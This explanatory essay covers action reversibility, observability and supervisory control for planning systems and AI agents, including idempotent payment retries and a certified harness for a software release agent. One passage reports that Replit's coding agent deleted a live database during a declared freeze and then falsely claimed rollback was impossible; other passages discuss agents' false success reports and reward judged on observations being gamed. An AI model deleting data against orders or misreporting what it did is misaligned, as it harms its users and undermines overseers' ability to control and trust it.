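A designer can check whether each action can be undone instead of searching the whole graph. *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) calls an action undoable if, whenever an agent takes it in a reachable state, some sequence of actions leads back to exactly that state. An undoable action never leads into a dead end, because the agent can go back and take whatever route to the goal it had before. Daum and colleagues also prove that an agent can always return to its initial state if and only if every action is undoable. The reachable states then form a single strongly connected component of the graph.

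In the corridor, the agent can undo every walking action but none of the three pushes. Only the last push leads to a dead end, though, and the other two are the only way to the goal. A supervisor that refused every irreversible action would leave the box in cell 2 forever. A more workable rule allows irreversible actions only for certain purposes. Daum and colleagues cite a planner for autonomous spacecraft that had to restrict them to repairing failures.

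Whether an agent can undo an action sometimes depends on facts the action doesn't change. Son and colleagues describe a suitcase with two latches, each of which needs its own key to open but no key to close. No action in their example obtains a key, so an agent can undo the closing of a latch only if it already has the right one. The steps needed to undo an action can also differ from state to state. In a satellite problem that Daum and colleagues use, switching an instrument off and on again loses its calibration, so the satellite has to turn to a calibration target, and how it gets there depends on where it was pointing. Their method searches for an undo plan that can check such facts and branch, rather than going through the states one by one. It often works on standard planning problems and on a model of cloud servers, though in some domains it doesn't scale well.

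An agent doesn't always need to return to exactly the same state. In another test problem, rewinding a film makes "movie rewound" true, and no action can make it false again, but this does no harm. Daum and colleagues therefore also test whether the agent can reach a state at least as good as the old one.

To undo an action, an agent needs information about the earlier state as well as a way back to it. Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2007) point out in *On Reversing Actions* that undoing an action differs from ordinary planning because the state to return to is in general unknown. An agent that has cleared Friday's calendar can create any booking, so there is a path back, but it may not know which bookings to create. An action can thus be irreversible in practice, even in a fully controllable environment, because the agent can't observe the past state.

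This matters for any tool with a fixed undo command. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) defines uniform reversibility, which requires a single reverse plan to work in every state under consideration. A theorem in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) shows that for this to hold in all states, the action's preconditions must fix the earlier value of everything that the action or its reversal affects. Otherwise the action turns two different states into the same one, and no fixed plan can lead back to both. "Clear Friday" has no precondition on what was on Friday's calendar, so no single plan can reverse it in all states.

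Checking whether a single action is reversible is also hard in the worst case. For actions with only one possible outcome, the problem is PSPACE-complete, like planning. Med, Morak and colleagues (2025) prove in *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* that when an action has several possible outcomes, deciding whether reversal is guaranteed is EXPTIME-complete, so some instances provably take exponential time.

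A yes-or-no answer leaves out the cost of reversing an action, which is the closest thing here to control energy in the two rooms. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) work through a shopping agent for which every action costs 1, except that returning a delivered item costs 10. Adding an item to the cart may fail if the item sells out, but either outcome takes one action to undo. If the agent places an order and the item has already shipped, getting back to the full cart takes a return, a new search and another attempt to add the item, for a total of 12. But that attempt may fail any number of times, so 12 is only the cost if all goes well, and no budget guarantees success. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person before it takes an action whose reversal cost has no acceptable guaranteed bound. This is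 a better rule than refusing everything irreversible, though it depends on the model including all the facts that matter, such as the days spent waiting for a refund, which the refund doesn't restore.

### When something else moves the box

So far only the worker has moved the box. If passers-by sometimes knock it from cell 4 to cell 5, the worker can still reach the goal but can no longer be sure of keeping the box there. Only the three states with the box in cell 2 or 3 are then secure.

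Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát (2020), in *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events*, study planning problems in which events outside the agent's control can lead to dead ends. They represent these events in the same form as actions, and let the agent and the environment take turns. They call a state safe if no sequence of events alone can lead from it to a dead end. An agent often has to pass through unsafe states to reach its goal, so their method looks for short plans that lead from one safe state to another whatever events occur on the way.

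To find such plans, the program tracks every fact that events could have made true or false by each step. It assumes that any event that might be possible will happen, and allows an action only if no event could have made its preconditions false. In one example, an underwater vehicle must collect samples and return while a ship may cross its path. The vehicle can safely pass through one cell on the ship's route because it gets there in five steps and the ship needs eight. The ship could reach another cell by the time the vehicle gets there, so the vehicle waits until it can see where the ship is and then passes behind it.

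Chrpa and colleagues compared this method with simpler ones on twelve problems, half of them with ships and half with platforms that shrink and vanish under the agent. They ran each method 100 times on each problem, and theirs succeeded every time. An agent that ignored events and made a new plan only when its next action became impossible succeeded in between 1 and 98 runs, depending on the problem. Replanning after every event did no better overall, and on one problem it never succeeded. By the time such an agent notices that something has gone wrong, it may already be in a dead end. A planner that tried to allow for every possible outcome solved only the easiest problems within half an hour.

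The perfect score depends on experts telling the program which states are safe, and on those states being close together. If three shrinking platforms lie in a row, no fixed sequence of moves is certain to cross them, so the agent waits in a safe state forever. A more flexible agent could step onto the first platform, look at the other two, and go back if they were too small.

### Control theory with on/off variables

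Control theorists study a version of these problems in Boolean control networks. *On Boolean Control Networks with Maximal Topological Entropy* (Laschov and Margaliot, 2014) describes these as systems that move in discrete steps and whose variables and inputs are either on or off. Logical formulas determine each variable's next value. Biologists use such networks to model genes that switch one another on and off.

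Daizhan Cheng and Hongsheng Qi showed in 2009 how to rewrite any Boolean network as a linear system, but Liu and Barabási note that the system has size $2^N$ for a network of $N$ variables. Each state becomes a column with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A matrix that encodes the same transitions as the state graph turns the column for one state into the column for the next.

The same can be done for the corridor. Let $M$ be a ten-by-ten matrix with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if a single action leads from state $j$ to state $i$, and a 0 otherwise. In the sum

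$$I + M + M^2 + \dots + M^9$$

the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is positive exactly when state $i$ is reachable from state $j$. Kalman's test also collects powers of a matrix, but it asks whether their columns span the space, whereas here the system is controllable if no entry is zero. For the corridor, 35 of the 100 entries are zero. Rank would tell us nothing useful, because the sum of two columns that represent states doesn't represent a state.

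The rewriting gives exact conditions for controllability but doesn't make the problem easier to solve. Liu and Barabási cite a proof that finding a control strategy for a general Boolean network is NP-hard, and that it becomes tractable only if the network is a tree or has at most one directed cycle. *A P Systems Variant for Reasoning about Sequential Controllability of Boolean Networks* (2023) proves that deciding whether a sequence of control settings can bring such a network to its target is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as Bylander's problem.

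*Minimal Controllability of Conjunctive Boolean Networks is NP-Complete* (2017) shows that finding the smallest set of variables to control is NP-complete even when every variable follows a very simple rule, switching on only if everything that feeds it is on. In the layered networks used for the proof, each variable in the last layer needs at least one feeder that feeds no other variable in that layer, because switching off a shared feeder switches off everything it feeds.

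Observability is even harder to check, according to *Observability of Boolean Networks via Set Controllability Approach* (2018), which converts it into a question about controllability. Suppose two copies of a system start in different states and receive the same inputs. An observer can tell the starting states apart if some sequence of inputs brings the copies to a point where their outputs differ. Checking this requires a search over pairs of states, which far outnumber single states.

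Suppose a sensor in the corridor reports only where the box is. If the box is in cell 4, an observer can find the worker's starting cell by sending the worker right and counting the moves until the box shifts. But that pushes the box into cell 5, and no other experiment gives the answer. In the two rooms, by contrast, extra heating or cooling never made a state unrecoverable as long as the system was controllable and the cooler was strong enough.

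### Direction, distance and missing actions

With an unlimited cooler, the two rooms can return to rest from exactly the temperatures they can reach from rest. In the corridor, the worker can get from the starting state to all nine others but can't return to it from any of them. A wiring diagram doesn't show this difference. If the worker could pull as well as push, all ten states would form a single component, but the diagram would be the same because the worker's position and the box's would still affect each other.

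The rooms also have a natural measure of error. A room that is a tenth of a degree too warm needs only slightly more cooling. In the corridor, the distance between a box and its goal doesn't indicate whether the error can be corrected. A box in cell 5 is only one cell from where it should be, and was in the right place one action earlier, but no sequence of actions can move it back.

A controllable linear system stays controllable if the numbers in its matrices change slightly, but the smallest change to a list of actions is to add or remove one, and that can create or remove dead ends. If the worker could also pull the box from cell 5 back to cell 4, there would be no dead ends left. If instead the worker could no longer push the box from cell 3 to cell 4, the three states with the box in cells 2 and 3 would become dead ends too.

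### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. Tom's Hardware reported that on the ninth day he discovered the agent had deleted a live company database, although he had ordered a freeze on changes.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed all earlier versions of the database, so a rollback was impossible. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY (2025) reproduced. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin recovered the data manually and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. California Insider reported in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups.

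So the state after the deletion was not a dead end for Lemkin, though it may have been one for the agent if none of its tools could restore a database. An agent's statement that recovery is impossible is therefore weak evidence about what people can do. Believing the agent and rebuilding the data from scratch would have wasted a lot of work.

Fortune reports that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving rollback and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases removes an action, like taking away the worker's last push. Rollback adds a way back, like letting the worker pull a box. A backup records the state to return to, which is the information Eiter and colleagues found to be missing in general. But deleting anything entered after the backup is still irreversible, and an agent with permission to delete backups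 can remove the way back.

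## A payment with no reply: finding out or fixing a hidden state

Unlike the worker in the corridor, who could always see where the box was, an agent that works over a network may not know what its last action did. Suppose it tells a payment service to send a supplier 400 euros, and the connection times out. The request may have got lost on the way, so that the supplier has received nothing, or the service may have paid and only its reply got lost. The agent sees the same timeout in both cases.

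*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) uses a case like this to define when a lost reply is dangerous. It is dangerous when two histories look the same to the agent and no next action is safe after both. A timed-out request to set the office thermostat to 20 degrees meets only the first condition, because the agent can't tell whether the setting changed but can safely send the request again. A payment meets both, because resending it pays twice if the first attempt succeeded, and giving up leaves it unpaid if the attempt failed. A better language model may infer more accurately which happened, but an observation that fits both can't establish which choice is right.

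An agent that gets no reply to a payment can retry blindly, sending the payment again without knowing whether the first one went through. It can also look the payment up in the service's ledger. If the original request carried a unique key, the agent can safely repeat the request with the same key. A service that supports such keys records the ones it has processed, and when it receives one again, it returns the earlier result without paying a second time.

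| Response | If the service had not paid | If the service had paid | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | Paid once | Paid twice | Nothing |
| Ledger query | Still unpaid | Still paid once | Which case it is in |
| Retry with the same key | Paid once | Paid once | Nothing |

Let the state be the number of times the supplier has received the money. A blind retry adds one, so 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2, and the two cases still differ. The ledger query reveals the state without changing it, and the agent can then pay if the state is 0. The keyed retry makes the state 1 whether it was 0 or 1. If the service sends the same reply either way, the agent never finds out whether its first request arrived, but it doesn't need to know because the supplier has been paid once in both cases.

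The key has to be in the original request. The service treats a retry as a new payment if the agent generates a new key for it or if the service no longer stores the old one.

### When the ledger is out of date

Some services answer queries from a copy of the ledger that lags behind the original. Right after the timeout, such a copy may show no payment whether or not the service has paid, so the agent can no longer use the query to tell the two states apart. An agent that believes the reply and pays again may pay twice, as with a blind retry.

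If the copy always catches up within ten minutes, the agent can wait ten minutes and then query to find out whether the service paid. If the delay has no known limit, "payment found" still proves that the service paid, but "no payment found" may come from a copy that hasn't caught up, however long the agent waits. A slow network can also make "no payment found" misleading, even when the ledger is current, because the original request may arrive after the service has answered the query. The keyed retry works in all these cases.

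### The starting state and the present state

In 1956 Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can find out about a machine by choosing its inputs and watching its outputs, without looking inside. Moore's machines have finitely many states, and every input produces an output and moves the machine to its next state. Researchers have since given names to three kinds of input sequence. In the notation used for observability above, where $Y(x,u)$ is what an observer sees and $\varphi(x,u)$ is where the system ends up, a sequence $u$ is

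$$\text{distinguishing if } x \neq x' \Rightarrow Y(x,u) \neq Y(x',u)$$

$$\text{homing if } Y(x,u) = Y(x',u) \Rightarrow \varphi(x,u) = \varphi(x',u)$$

$$\text{synchronizing if } \varphi(x,u) = \varphi(x',u)$$

for all states $x$ and $x'$ that the machine might have started in. A distinguishing sequence reveals where the machine started, and a homing sequence reveals where it is now. A synchronizing sequence, also called a reset word, brings the machine to the same state from every start, so nobody has to watch the outputs. After the timeout, querying a current ledger is a distinguishing sequence of length one, and the keyed retry is a synchronizing one. Both are also homing sequences.

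A machine can have a homing sequence and neither of the others. Suppose a payment service first holds the money and settles the payment later, so that after a timeout the payment may be absent, held or settled. The agent has two commands:

| Command | Absent | Held | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | "Nothing pending", stays absent | "Nothing pending", becomes absent | "Too late", stays settled |
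| Settle | "No such payment", stays absent | "Settled", becomes settled | "Settled", stays settled |

The reply to either command reveals the payment's present state. After a cancellation, "too late" means that the payment has settled, and "nothing pending" means that there is no payment. But after "nothing pending", the agent can no longer find out whether the service had been holding the money, because cancelling turns "held" into "absent" and gives the same reply for both. The settle command would have separated those two states but merged "held" with "settled". So each pair of states has a command that separates it, but no experiment distinguishes all three starting states, even if the agent chooses each command based on earlier replies, because the first command already merges two of them. No sequence of commands synchronizes this machine either, since neither command changes the state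 of an absent or settled payment.

Moore proved that machines like this exist. He also proved that if every pair of states can be separated, some experiment always reveals the present state. The experimenter keeps a list of the states the machine may now be in. In each round, the experimenter picks two and applies a sequence that separates them. The outputs rule out at least one of the two. The remaining candidates move to new states, and some may merge, but the list never grows. A machine with $n$ states therefore needs at most $n-1$ rounds.

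Letting the experimenter react to the outputs also helps. David Lee and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 1994 that a fast method can decide whether a machine has an adaptive distinguishing experiment. Deciding whether it has a distinguishing sequence fixed in advance is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning in the corridor's language of facts and actions.

### Why the choice of action matters

The two rooms have no such trade-off. For any given settings, the cooler changes the temperatures by the same amount wherever they started, so the settings don't affect whether the readings can separate two starting states. Different temperatures may get closer over time but never become identical, so anyone who knows the present temperatures and the past settings can calculate the starting ones. In linear systems that move in discrete steps, different states can merge, but which states merge doesn't depend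 on the input.

The same input to a payment service can have a different effect in each state. Cancelling wipes out a held payment but leaves a settled one unchanged, so the command chosen determines which states give different replies and which become the same. Some nonlinear continuous systems also behave this way, such as the earlier thermometer whose readings did not distinguish hot from cold.

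What an overseer can later learn from the log depends on whether the agent cancelled or settled. If the agent cancelled, even a complete record of calls and replies may not show whether the service had been holding the supplier's money. If the agent settled, the log would show whether the service had received the request, but not whether the payment was still on hold or had already settled.

### How long a reset can take

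One call puts the payment in a known state, but other systems take longer. Suppose a cover hides a dial with four positions. A button marked Turn moves the dial forward one position, and from 4 back to 1. A button marked Nudge moves it from 4 to 1 and does nothing in the other positions. After one Nudge, the dial can only be at 1, 2 or 3. Three Turns take these to 4, 1 and 2, and another Nudge leaves only 1 and 2. Three more Turns take these to 4 and 1, and a final Nudge leaves only 1. These nine presses bring the dial to position 1 from any start.

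No shorter sequence works. Ján Černý showed in 1964 that a dial of this kind with $n$ positions needs exactly $(n-1)^2$ presses. The Černý conjecture is that every $n$-state machine with a reset word has one of at most $(n-1)^2$ inputs. *Synchronizing Automata* (Szykuła, 2026) lists the conjecture as open, and *Shortest Synchronizing Words on Product Automata* (Fernau, 2026) still treated it as open in November. The best proved upper limit grows as about $0.1654n^3$. For a machine with 100 states, that is roughly 165,000 inputs, compared with 9,801 if the conjecture is true.

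Mathematicians have proved the Černý conjecture for many special classes of machine, and *List of Results on the Černý Conjecture* (2025) is a running record of these proofs. In July 2026, Zhu proved it for another class, machines in which repeating some single input drives every state into one cycle (*The Černý Conjecture for One-Cluster Automata via Annular Spectral Descent*). Zhu produced the proof with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

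Typical machines reset much faster than the dial. Szykuła cites a proof that a randomly wired machine with two inputs almost always has a reset word of length at most on the order of $\sqrt{n}\log n$. Checking whether a reset word exists is also easy, because a machine has one exactly when every pair of its states can merge. Checking all the pairs takes time that grows with the square of the number of states. *Synchronizing groups and weakly perfect graphs* (2026) explains that, in matrix terms, some combination of the inputs must have rank 1. That is the lowest possible rank, whereas Kalman's test for the two rooms required the highest.

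Resets also have physical uses. *Tilt Automata* (2026) considers how to gather scattered particles in one place using a single external control that moves them all at once. Each particle corresponds to one possible starting state.

After a timeout, an agent has to merge only the few states that fit what it has seen. Deciding whether a given set of states can be merged is PSPACE-complete, even though the agent doesn't have to reset the whole machine. If every pair of states can merge, the agent can bring two candidates together without worrying about where the others go. Otherwise, merging two candidates may send a third to a state from which it can never join them. A payment service that never gives refunds works this way, because a supplier who has been paid twice can't go back to having been paid once.

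### Planning with sets of possible states

A planner can handle all these cases by keeping track of every state that fits the evidence. Cimatti and Roveri (2000), in *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, call such a set a belief state. If $b$ is the belief state before an input $u$, and the reply is $y$, the belief state afterwards is

$$b' = \{\varphi(x,u) : x \in b,\ Y(x,u) = y\}$$

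After the timeout, the agent's belief state is $\{0,1\}$. A blind retry changes it to $\{1,2\}$, and a keyed retry changes it to $\{1\}$. Checking a current ledger narrows it to $\{0\}$ or $\{1\}$, depending on the reply, while checking a permanently stale one leaves it unchanged.

Conformant planning looks for a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every state in the belief state, without any observations. In Cimatti and Roveri's example, one of two packages contains a bomb. Dunking the right package in a toilet disarms the bomb, but dunking either package may clog the toilet, which then takes no more packages until it is flushed. The agent doesn't know which package holds the bomb or whether the toilet is clogged. The plan is to flush, dunk the first package, flush, dunk the second and flush again. Each flush cuts the number of possible states from four to two, and each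 dunk brings it back to four. At the end the bomb is harmless and the toilet is clear, but two states are still possible because the agent doesn't know which package held the bomb.

Cimatti and Roveri allow an action only if its preconditions hold in every state in the belief state, and call plans that break this rule "reckless". If paying requires the bill to be unpaid, the rule forbids a blind retry. A contingent plan can branch on observations, so it can query the ledger and pay if the payment is missing.

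The difficulty is the number of belief states. A system with $n$ states has $2^n - 1$ belief states, so the corridor has 1,023. Ten yes-or-no facts can describe 1,024 states, which give about $10^{308}$ belief states. Patrik Haslum and Peter Jonsson showed in 1999 that conformant planning is EXPSPACE-complete, so a planner may need memory exponential in the length of the problem's description, whereas ordinary planning needs only polynomial memory. Jussi Rintanen showed in 2004 that contingent planning with partial observations is harder still and can take doubly exponential time. Planners handle this by storing large sets in compressed form. Cimatti and Roveri's program also searches backwards from the goal until it finds a shortest plan or establishes that there is none. It outperformed its competitors, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

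Often the agent also knows how likely each state is. If one timeout in five happens after the service has paid, the belief state after a timeout consists of probabilities, 0.8 for unpaid and 0.2 for paid. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide, for every problem of this kind, whether some plan reaches the goal with more than a given probability. A finite system has finitely many sets of states, so a search through them must end, but probabilities can take infinitely many values, and a longer plan might always do slightly better. Limiting the number of steps makes the problem decidable, and an agent with one payment to resolve rarely needs more than a few.

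### The cheapest experiment that answers the question

Most people who investigate a lost payment need the answer to one question about the payment service, not its whole state. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Certified Task-Conditioned Active Observability*, work out how much interaction it takes to answer a given question. They label each possible starting state with the answer that would be correct if that state were the true one. The observer can stop as soon as all the remaining possible states have the same label.

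Let $S$ be the set of remaining candidates, each with its label and its present state, and let $D(S)$ be the cost of the cheapest experiment in the worst case. If all the labels agree, $D(S) = 0$. Otherwise

$$D(S) = \min_{a}\left\{c(a) + \max_{y} D(S_{a,y})\right\}$$

Here $c(a)$ is the cost of action $a$, and $S_{a,y}$ contains the candidates that would give the reply $y$, each updated to its state after the action. The minimum is over actions because the observer chooses the action, and the maximum is over replies because the observer has to be ready for the least helpful one. If no experiment ever brings the labels into agreement, $D(S)$ is infinite.

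Take the service that holds payments before settling them, and let each command have a cost of 1. The agent can find out whether the payment had already settled by cancelling, and whether the service had ever received the request by settling, so each question has a cost of 1. But finding out which of the three states the payment was in has infinite cost. A system can therefore be observable for one question and unobservable for another, even when both are about the same past moment. A low-cost command may still be a bad idea for other reasons, such as cancelling a payment that the supplier was waiting for. The recursion takes such reasons into account only if they are included in the costs.

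The same paper gives an impossibility result for states that look alike. Suppose an observer may give a wrong answer with probability at most $\alpha$ and decline to answer with probability at most $\beta$. If two candidates have different labels but produce the same observations in every experiment, no observer can meet both limits when $2\alpha + \beta < 1$. If the first candidate is true, the observer must give its label with probability at least $1-\alpha-\beta$. If the second is true, the observations are the same, so the observer gives the first label just as often. That answer is now wrong, so its probability can be at most $\alpha$, which requires $1-\alpha-\beta \le \alpha$, or $2\alpha + \beta \ge 1$. With a permanently stale ledger and no other source of information, an observer that must never be wrong about the payment therefore has to decline every time.

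Zhang and Xu tested a program that follows these ideas on 72 tasks in two simulated systems, each with 24 on/off variables and 96 commands. Some commands secretly did something other than what the observer had ordered, and some sensor readings were wrong. All six versions of the program identified the state correctly in every task, so the results mainly concern how much computation and how many sensor readings each version needed. A version that worked out all the alternatives at the start needed 8.6 million computation steps and an average of 104 sensor readings. A version that first checked the expected state, and worked out alternatives only if the readings contradicted it, needed 1.7 million steps and 89 readings. Most of the computation was avoidable because nothing unexpected had happened in 52 of the tasks.

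In a larger test with 2,000 operations, the program kept only the best-scoring candidates. This removed about 86% of them but reduced sensor readings by only 2%. The program was right 1,999 times and declined to answer once. The tests used simulated on/off models and random automata, not the high-dimensional physical systems mentioned in the paper's abstract. The guarantees also assume that the observer has a correct model of every candidate, so they don't cover a payment service with a fault that nobody has listed.

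### How much an observation can help

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, put a limit on the value of looking before acting. They measure uncertainty in bits, so that two equally likely states amount to one bit. Let $\Delta H$ be the amount by which a controller reduces the uncertainty about the system's state. For a controller that observes first, they prove that

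$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$$

where $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ is the largest reduction that any available action can achieve without an observation, and $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits that the controller's observation provides about the state. Each observed bit is worth at most one bit of control.

Suppose half of all timeouts happen after the service has paid, and the agent can only pay again or do nothing. Neither action reduces the uncertainty about the number of payments, because doing nothing leaves it at zero or one and paying again makes it one or two. An up-to-date ledger gives the agent the one bit of information it needs to make sure the supplier is paid exactly once. If the ledger is permanently stale, its replies contain no information about whether the payment went through, so no rule for interpreting them can help.

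If the ledger misses one in ten of the payments the service has made, a query supplies about 0.76 bits of information. An agent that pays again whenever the ledger shows nothing removes about 0.71 bits of uncertainty, slightly below the 0.76-bit limit, and pays twice after 5% of timeouts. The keyed retry removes the whole bit without any observation because it leads to the same state whether or not the first payment went through. Touchette and Lloyd make the same point about an action that sets a bit to 0 whatever its value.

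This measure ignores whether the final state is a good one. An agent that always paid twice would leave no uncertainty about the final state. People who want to keep a system within a set of safe states therefore need to know which states are still possible, as well as how many bits of uncertainty remain.

### Faults at the tool interface

Wang tested how much the interface matters to language-model agents by keeping the tasks, services, faults and starting states the same and changing only the information the tools returned or the actions they allowed. The agents ran on Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. The test program triggered the faults at fixed points in the simulated services' operation. To simulate a lost reply, it let an action take effect and then dropped the response. It also interrupted calls, erased a running process's memory of what it was doing, and changed records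 or permissions between the agent's plan and its action. In other runs, a tool reported success when nothing had happened, or failure when the change had gone through.

Wang judged the results from the final state of the service and a full record of events, and disregarded the agent's own account except when testing whether it was true. Refusing or stopping counted as correct when the rules required it. *STATE2STATE* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead judges success by what the agent can see. It trains agents to reach target states and rewards them when the text the environment returns matches the text for the target state. The method is restricted to environments where observations reliably indicate the state. If a payment service showed only "paid", an agent trained this way could pay twice and still earn its reward.

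When replies were lost, interfaces that gave each action an identity and made repeats safe reduced duplicate actions by 57 percentage points compared with the older kind of interface. The benefit was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the other two models. When records or permissions had changed, stronger rules for writing data cut unsafe changes by 50 percentage points. One such rule is the guarded write, which the service carries out only if the record hasn't changed since the agent read it. This also protects against stale data, because the service checks the state when it acts.

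Letting agents check the real outcome reduced false final reports by 28 points overall. The reduction was 35 points for Qwen and 48 for DeepSeek, but zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose reports were already cautious enough to avoid these errors. A careful model can therefore do without some of this help, but every model needed a way to resume an interrupted call and a record that survives when a process loses its memory. In every matched pair of runs, agents recovered only when they had these features. This result was nearly inevitable, because the faults removed exactly what those features preserve. The figures for duplicates and false reports are more informative, because models could partly compensate for a poor interface in those cases.

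Wang repeated the tests for duplicate and unsafe actions with SQLite, a widely used database program. The weaker interfaces led to nine duplicates and three unsafe changes, and the stronger ones led to none. Since Wang caused every fault on purpose, the percentages do not indicate how often agents pay twice in ordinary use. An agent also can't always add the missing protection itself. For many older services, a developer has to work out whether a request is safe to repeat and what would prove that it took effect.

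## A software release agent: safety when some events cannot be refused

A supervisor can refuse a payment before an agent makes it, but not a server crash or a customer's cancellation. Supervisory control theory deals with systems in which some events need the supervisor's permission and others happen regardless. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham set it out in 1987 for systems that change through separate events, such as production lines and communication protocols.

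In the theory, an event is controllable if the supervisor can disable it and uncontrollable otherwise. In the basic version, the supervisor only decides, after each event, which controllable events may come next. It can't force any event to happen.

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies the theory to an agent that releases software. The agent plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan, asks a human reviewer for approval and then starts a rollout, which puts the new version into use. After an incident, the company freezes releases, and nothing may go live until the freeze ends. The agent's tool calls are controllable, but incidents, test results and the reviewer's decision are not.

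### When a supervisor exists

Let $G$ contain every sequence of events that could occur without a supervisor, and let $H$ contain the sequences that the company accepts, along with all their beginnings. If the supervisor sees every event, it can restrict the system to exactly $H$ if and only if $H$ is controllable:

$$s \in H,\ e \text{ uncontrollable},\ se \in G \ \Rightarrow\ se \in H$$

Here $se$ is the sequence $s$ followed by the event $e$. The condition means that no uncontrollable event can turn an acceptable history into an unacceptable one. "Controllable" here describes a rule, not a system as in Kalman's definition. "No rollout starts during a freeze" is controllable because the supervisor can refuse the start, but "No incident happens on a Friday" is not, because the supervisor can't refuse an incident.

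A supervisor that misses some events faces a further condition. As Tong and Cai (2026), in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, explain, it can enforce $H$ exactly if and only if $H$ is both controllable and observable. Lin and Wonham defined observability for this purpose. Let $P(s)$ be the part of $s$ that the supervisor sees. Then $H$ is observable if, for any two histories $s$ and $s'$ in $H$ with $P(s) = P(s')$ and any controllable event $e$,

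$$se \in H,\ s'e \in G \ \Rightarrow\ s'e \in H$$

In other words, two histories that look the same to the supervisor must never require different decisions about the same event. If nobody tells the supervisor about freezes, a history with a freeze looks the same as one without, but publishing is acceptable only if there is no freeze. The supervisor then has to either refuse every publication or risk allowing one during a freeze.

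This requirement is weaker than Kalman's observability, because the supervisor doesn't need to know the system's state if the same decision is right in every state the system might be in. Similarly, the keyed retry worked because it was safe whether or not the payment service had received the first request.

Events the supervisor can't see can also leave no single best supervisor. Suppose two scripts, A and B, can each publish a release, but only one may. The supervisor can block either script but can't see when A has run. Allowing both risks publishing twice, so it must allow only A or only B, and each choice permits something the other forbids. A supervisor that sees every event never has to make this choice, because it can allow whichever script runs first and then block the other.

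### Computing the most permissive supervisor

When the supervisor sees the whole state and the number of states is finite, a program can compute the supervisor that refuses as little as possible. It needs to know which states are forbidden and which count as finished. The supervisor must keep the system out of the forbidden states and must always leave some way to finish, since otherwise it could simply refuse everything. The computation has four steps:

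1. Start with all reachable states and remove the forbidden ones.
2. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state. Repeat until there are none left.
3. Remove every state from which no path through the remaining states leads to a finished one.
4. If step 3 removed anything, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The remaining states form a set $K$. The supervisor permits a controllable event exactly when it leads to a state in $K$. If the initial state is in $K$, the system never leaves $K$, because the supervisor refuses every controllable event that would lead out and step 2 ensures that no uncontrollable event does. Step 3 ensures that the task can always finish. If the initial state isn't in $K$, no supervisor meets both requirements.

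The computed supervisor permits everything that any other supervisor meeting both requirements permits. None of the states that can occur under the other supervisor is forbidden, no uncontrollable event leads out of them, and each has a path to a finish that stays among them. The four steps therefore never remove any of these states, so all of them are in $K$.

The corridor puzzle with careless passers-by is a small example. If we forbid the dead ends with the box in cell 5, step 1 removes them. Step 2 then removes the states with the box in cell 4, because a passer-by might knock it into cell 5. This leaves the three states in which the box is secure.

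Gu and Zhu show that the computation takes time at most proportional to the square of the number of states times the number of possible events. The computation is done before the agent starts work, and at run time the supervisor only looks up the current state in a table. But the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the system's description, as it can in planning.

### The release process as a Petri net

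Gu and Zhu describe the release process as a Petri net, a kind of diagram in which marks move between places. A transition, which represents an event, can occur only if its input places hold the marks it needs. When it occurs, it removes those marks and adds marks to its output places. The state of the net is the number of marks in each place. The release net has 20 places and 18 transitions.

A mark for the task starts in "requested" and moves on when the agent plans the patch. It then splits into one mark for the tests and one for the security scan, which can run in either order. The two marks merge once both checks are done. If the results are good, the agent requests a review, and if the reviewer approves, a mark appears in "approved". Starting the rollout uses up that mark.

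One approval therefore can't authorise two rollouts. If no approval exists at the beginning, the number of marks in "approved" is always

$$\text{approvals given} - \text{rollouts started} \ \ge\ 0$$

because a place can't hold fewer than zero marks. This guarantee follows from the net's structure, without any search through its states, and it holds for any number of approvals. A yes-or-no fact such as "approved" would stay true after the first rollout unless some action made it false.

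A transition can also check for a mark without using it up. Starting a rollout requires a mark in "no freeze" and puts it back. An incident moves that mark to "frozen", and the end of the freeze returns it to "no freeze". Because an incident can occur at any time, counting marks isn't enough to enforce the freeze rule, so the four-step computation is needed.

When the agent proposes a tool call, the harness matches it to a transition in the net. The call goes ahead only if a separate validator accepts its arguments, the required marks are present in the net, and the supervisor permits the transition. The net and the supervisor restrict which actions occur, in what order and how often, but they can't detect a backdoor in an approved patch.

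### A rollout that nobody can stop

In the simplest version of the rollout, the deployment infrastructure finishes whatever the agent has started, and the release then goes live. The supervisor can refuse the start but not the completion. This version has 30 reachable states, and the computation removes six of them:

- In two states a release has gone live during a freeze. These are forbidden, which leaves 28.
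- In one state a rollout is under way during a freeze. Its completion would lead to a forbidden state, which leaves 27.
- In one state a rollout is under way and there is no freeze. An incident would lead to the state just removed, which leaves 26.
- In two states the agent holds an approval it hasn't used. No rollout may start any more, so the task can never finish, which leaves 24.

Under the resulting supervisor, the system can reach 20 states, and no release has gone live in any of them. The other four states are harmless, but the system can reach them only by starting a rollout. A more reliable agent wouldn't help, because an incident can occur even after a rollout is started properly.

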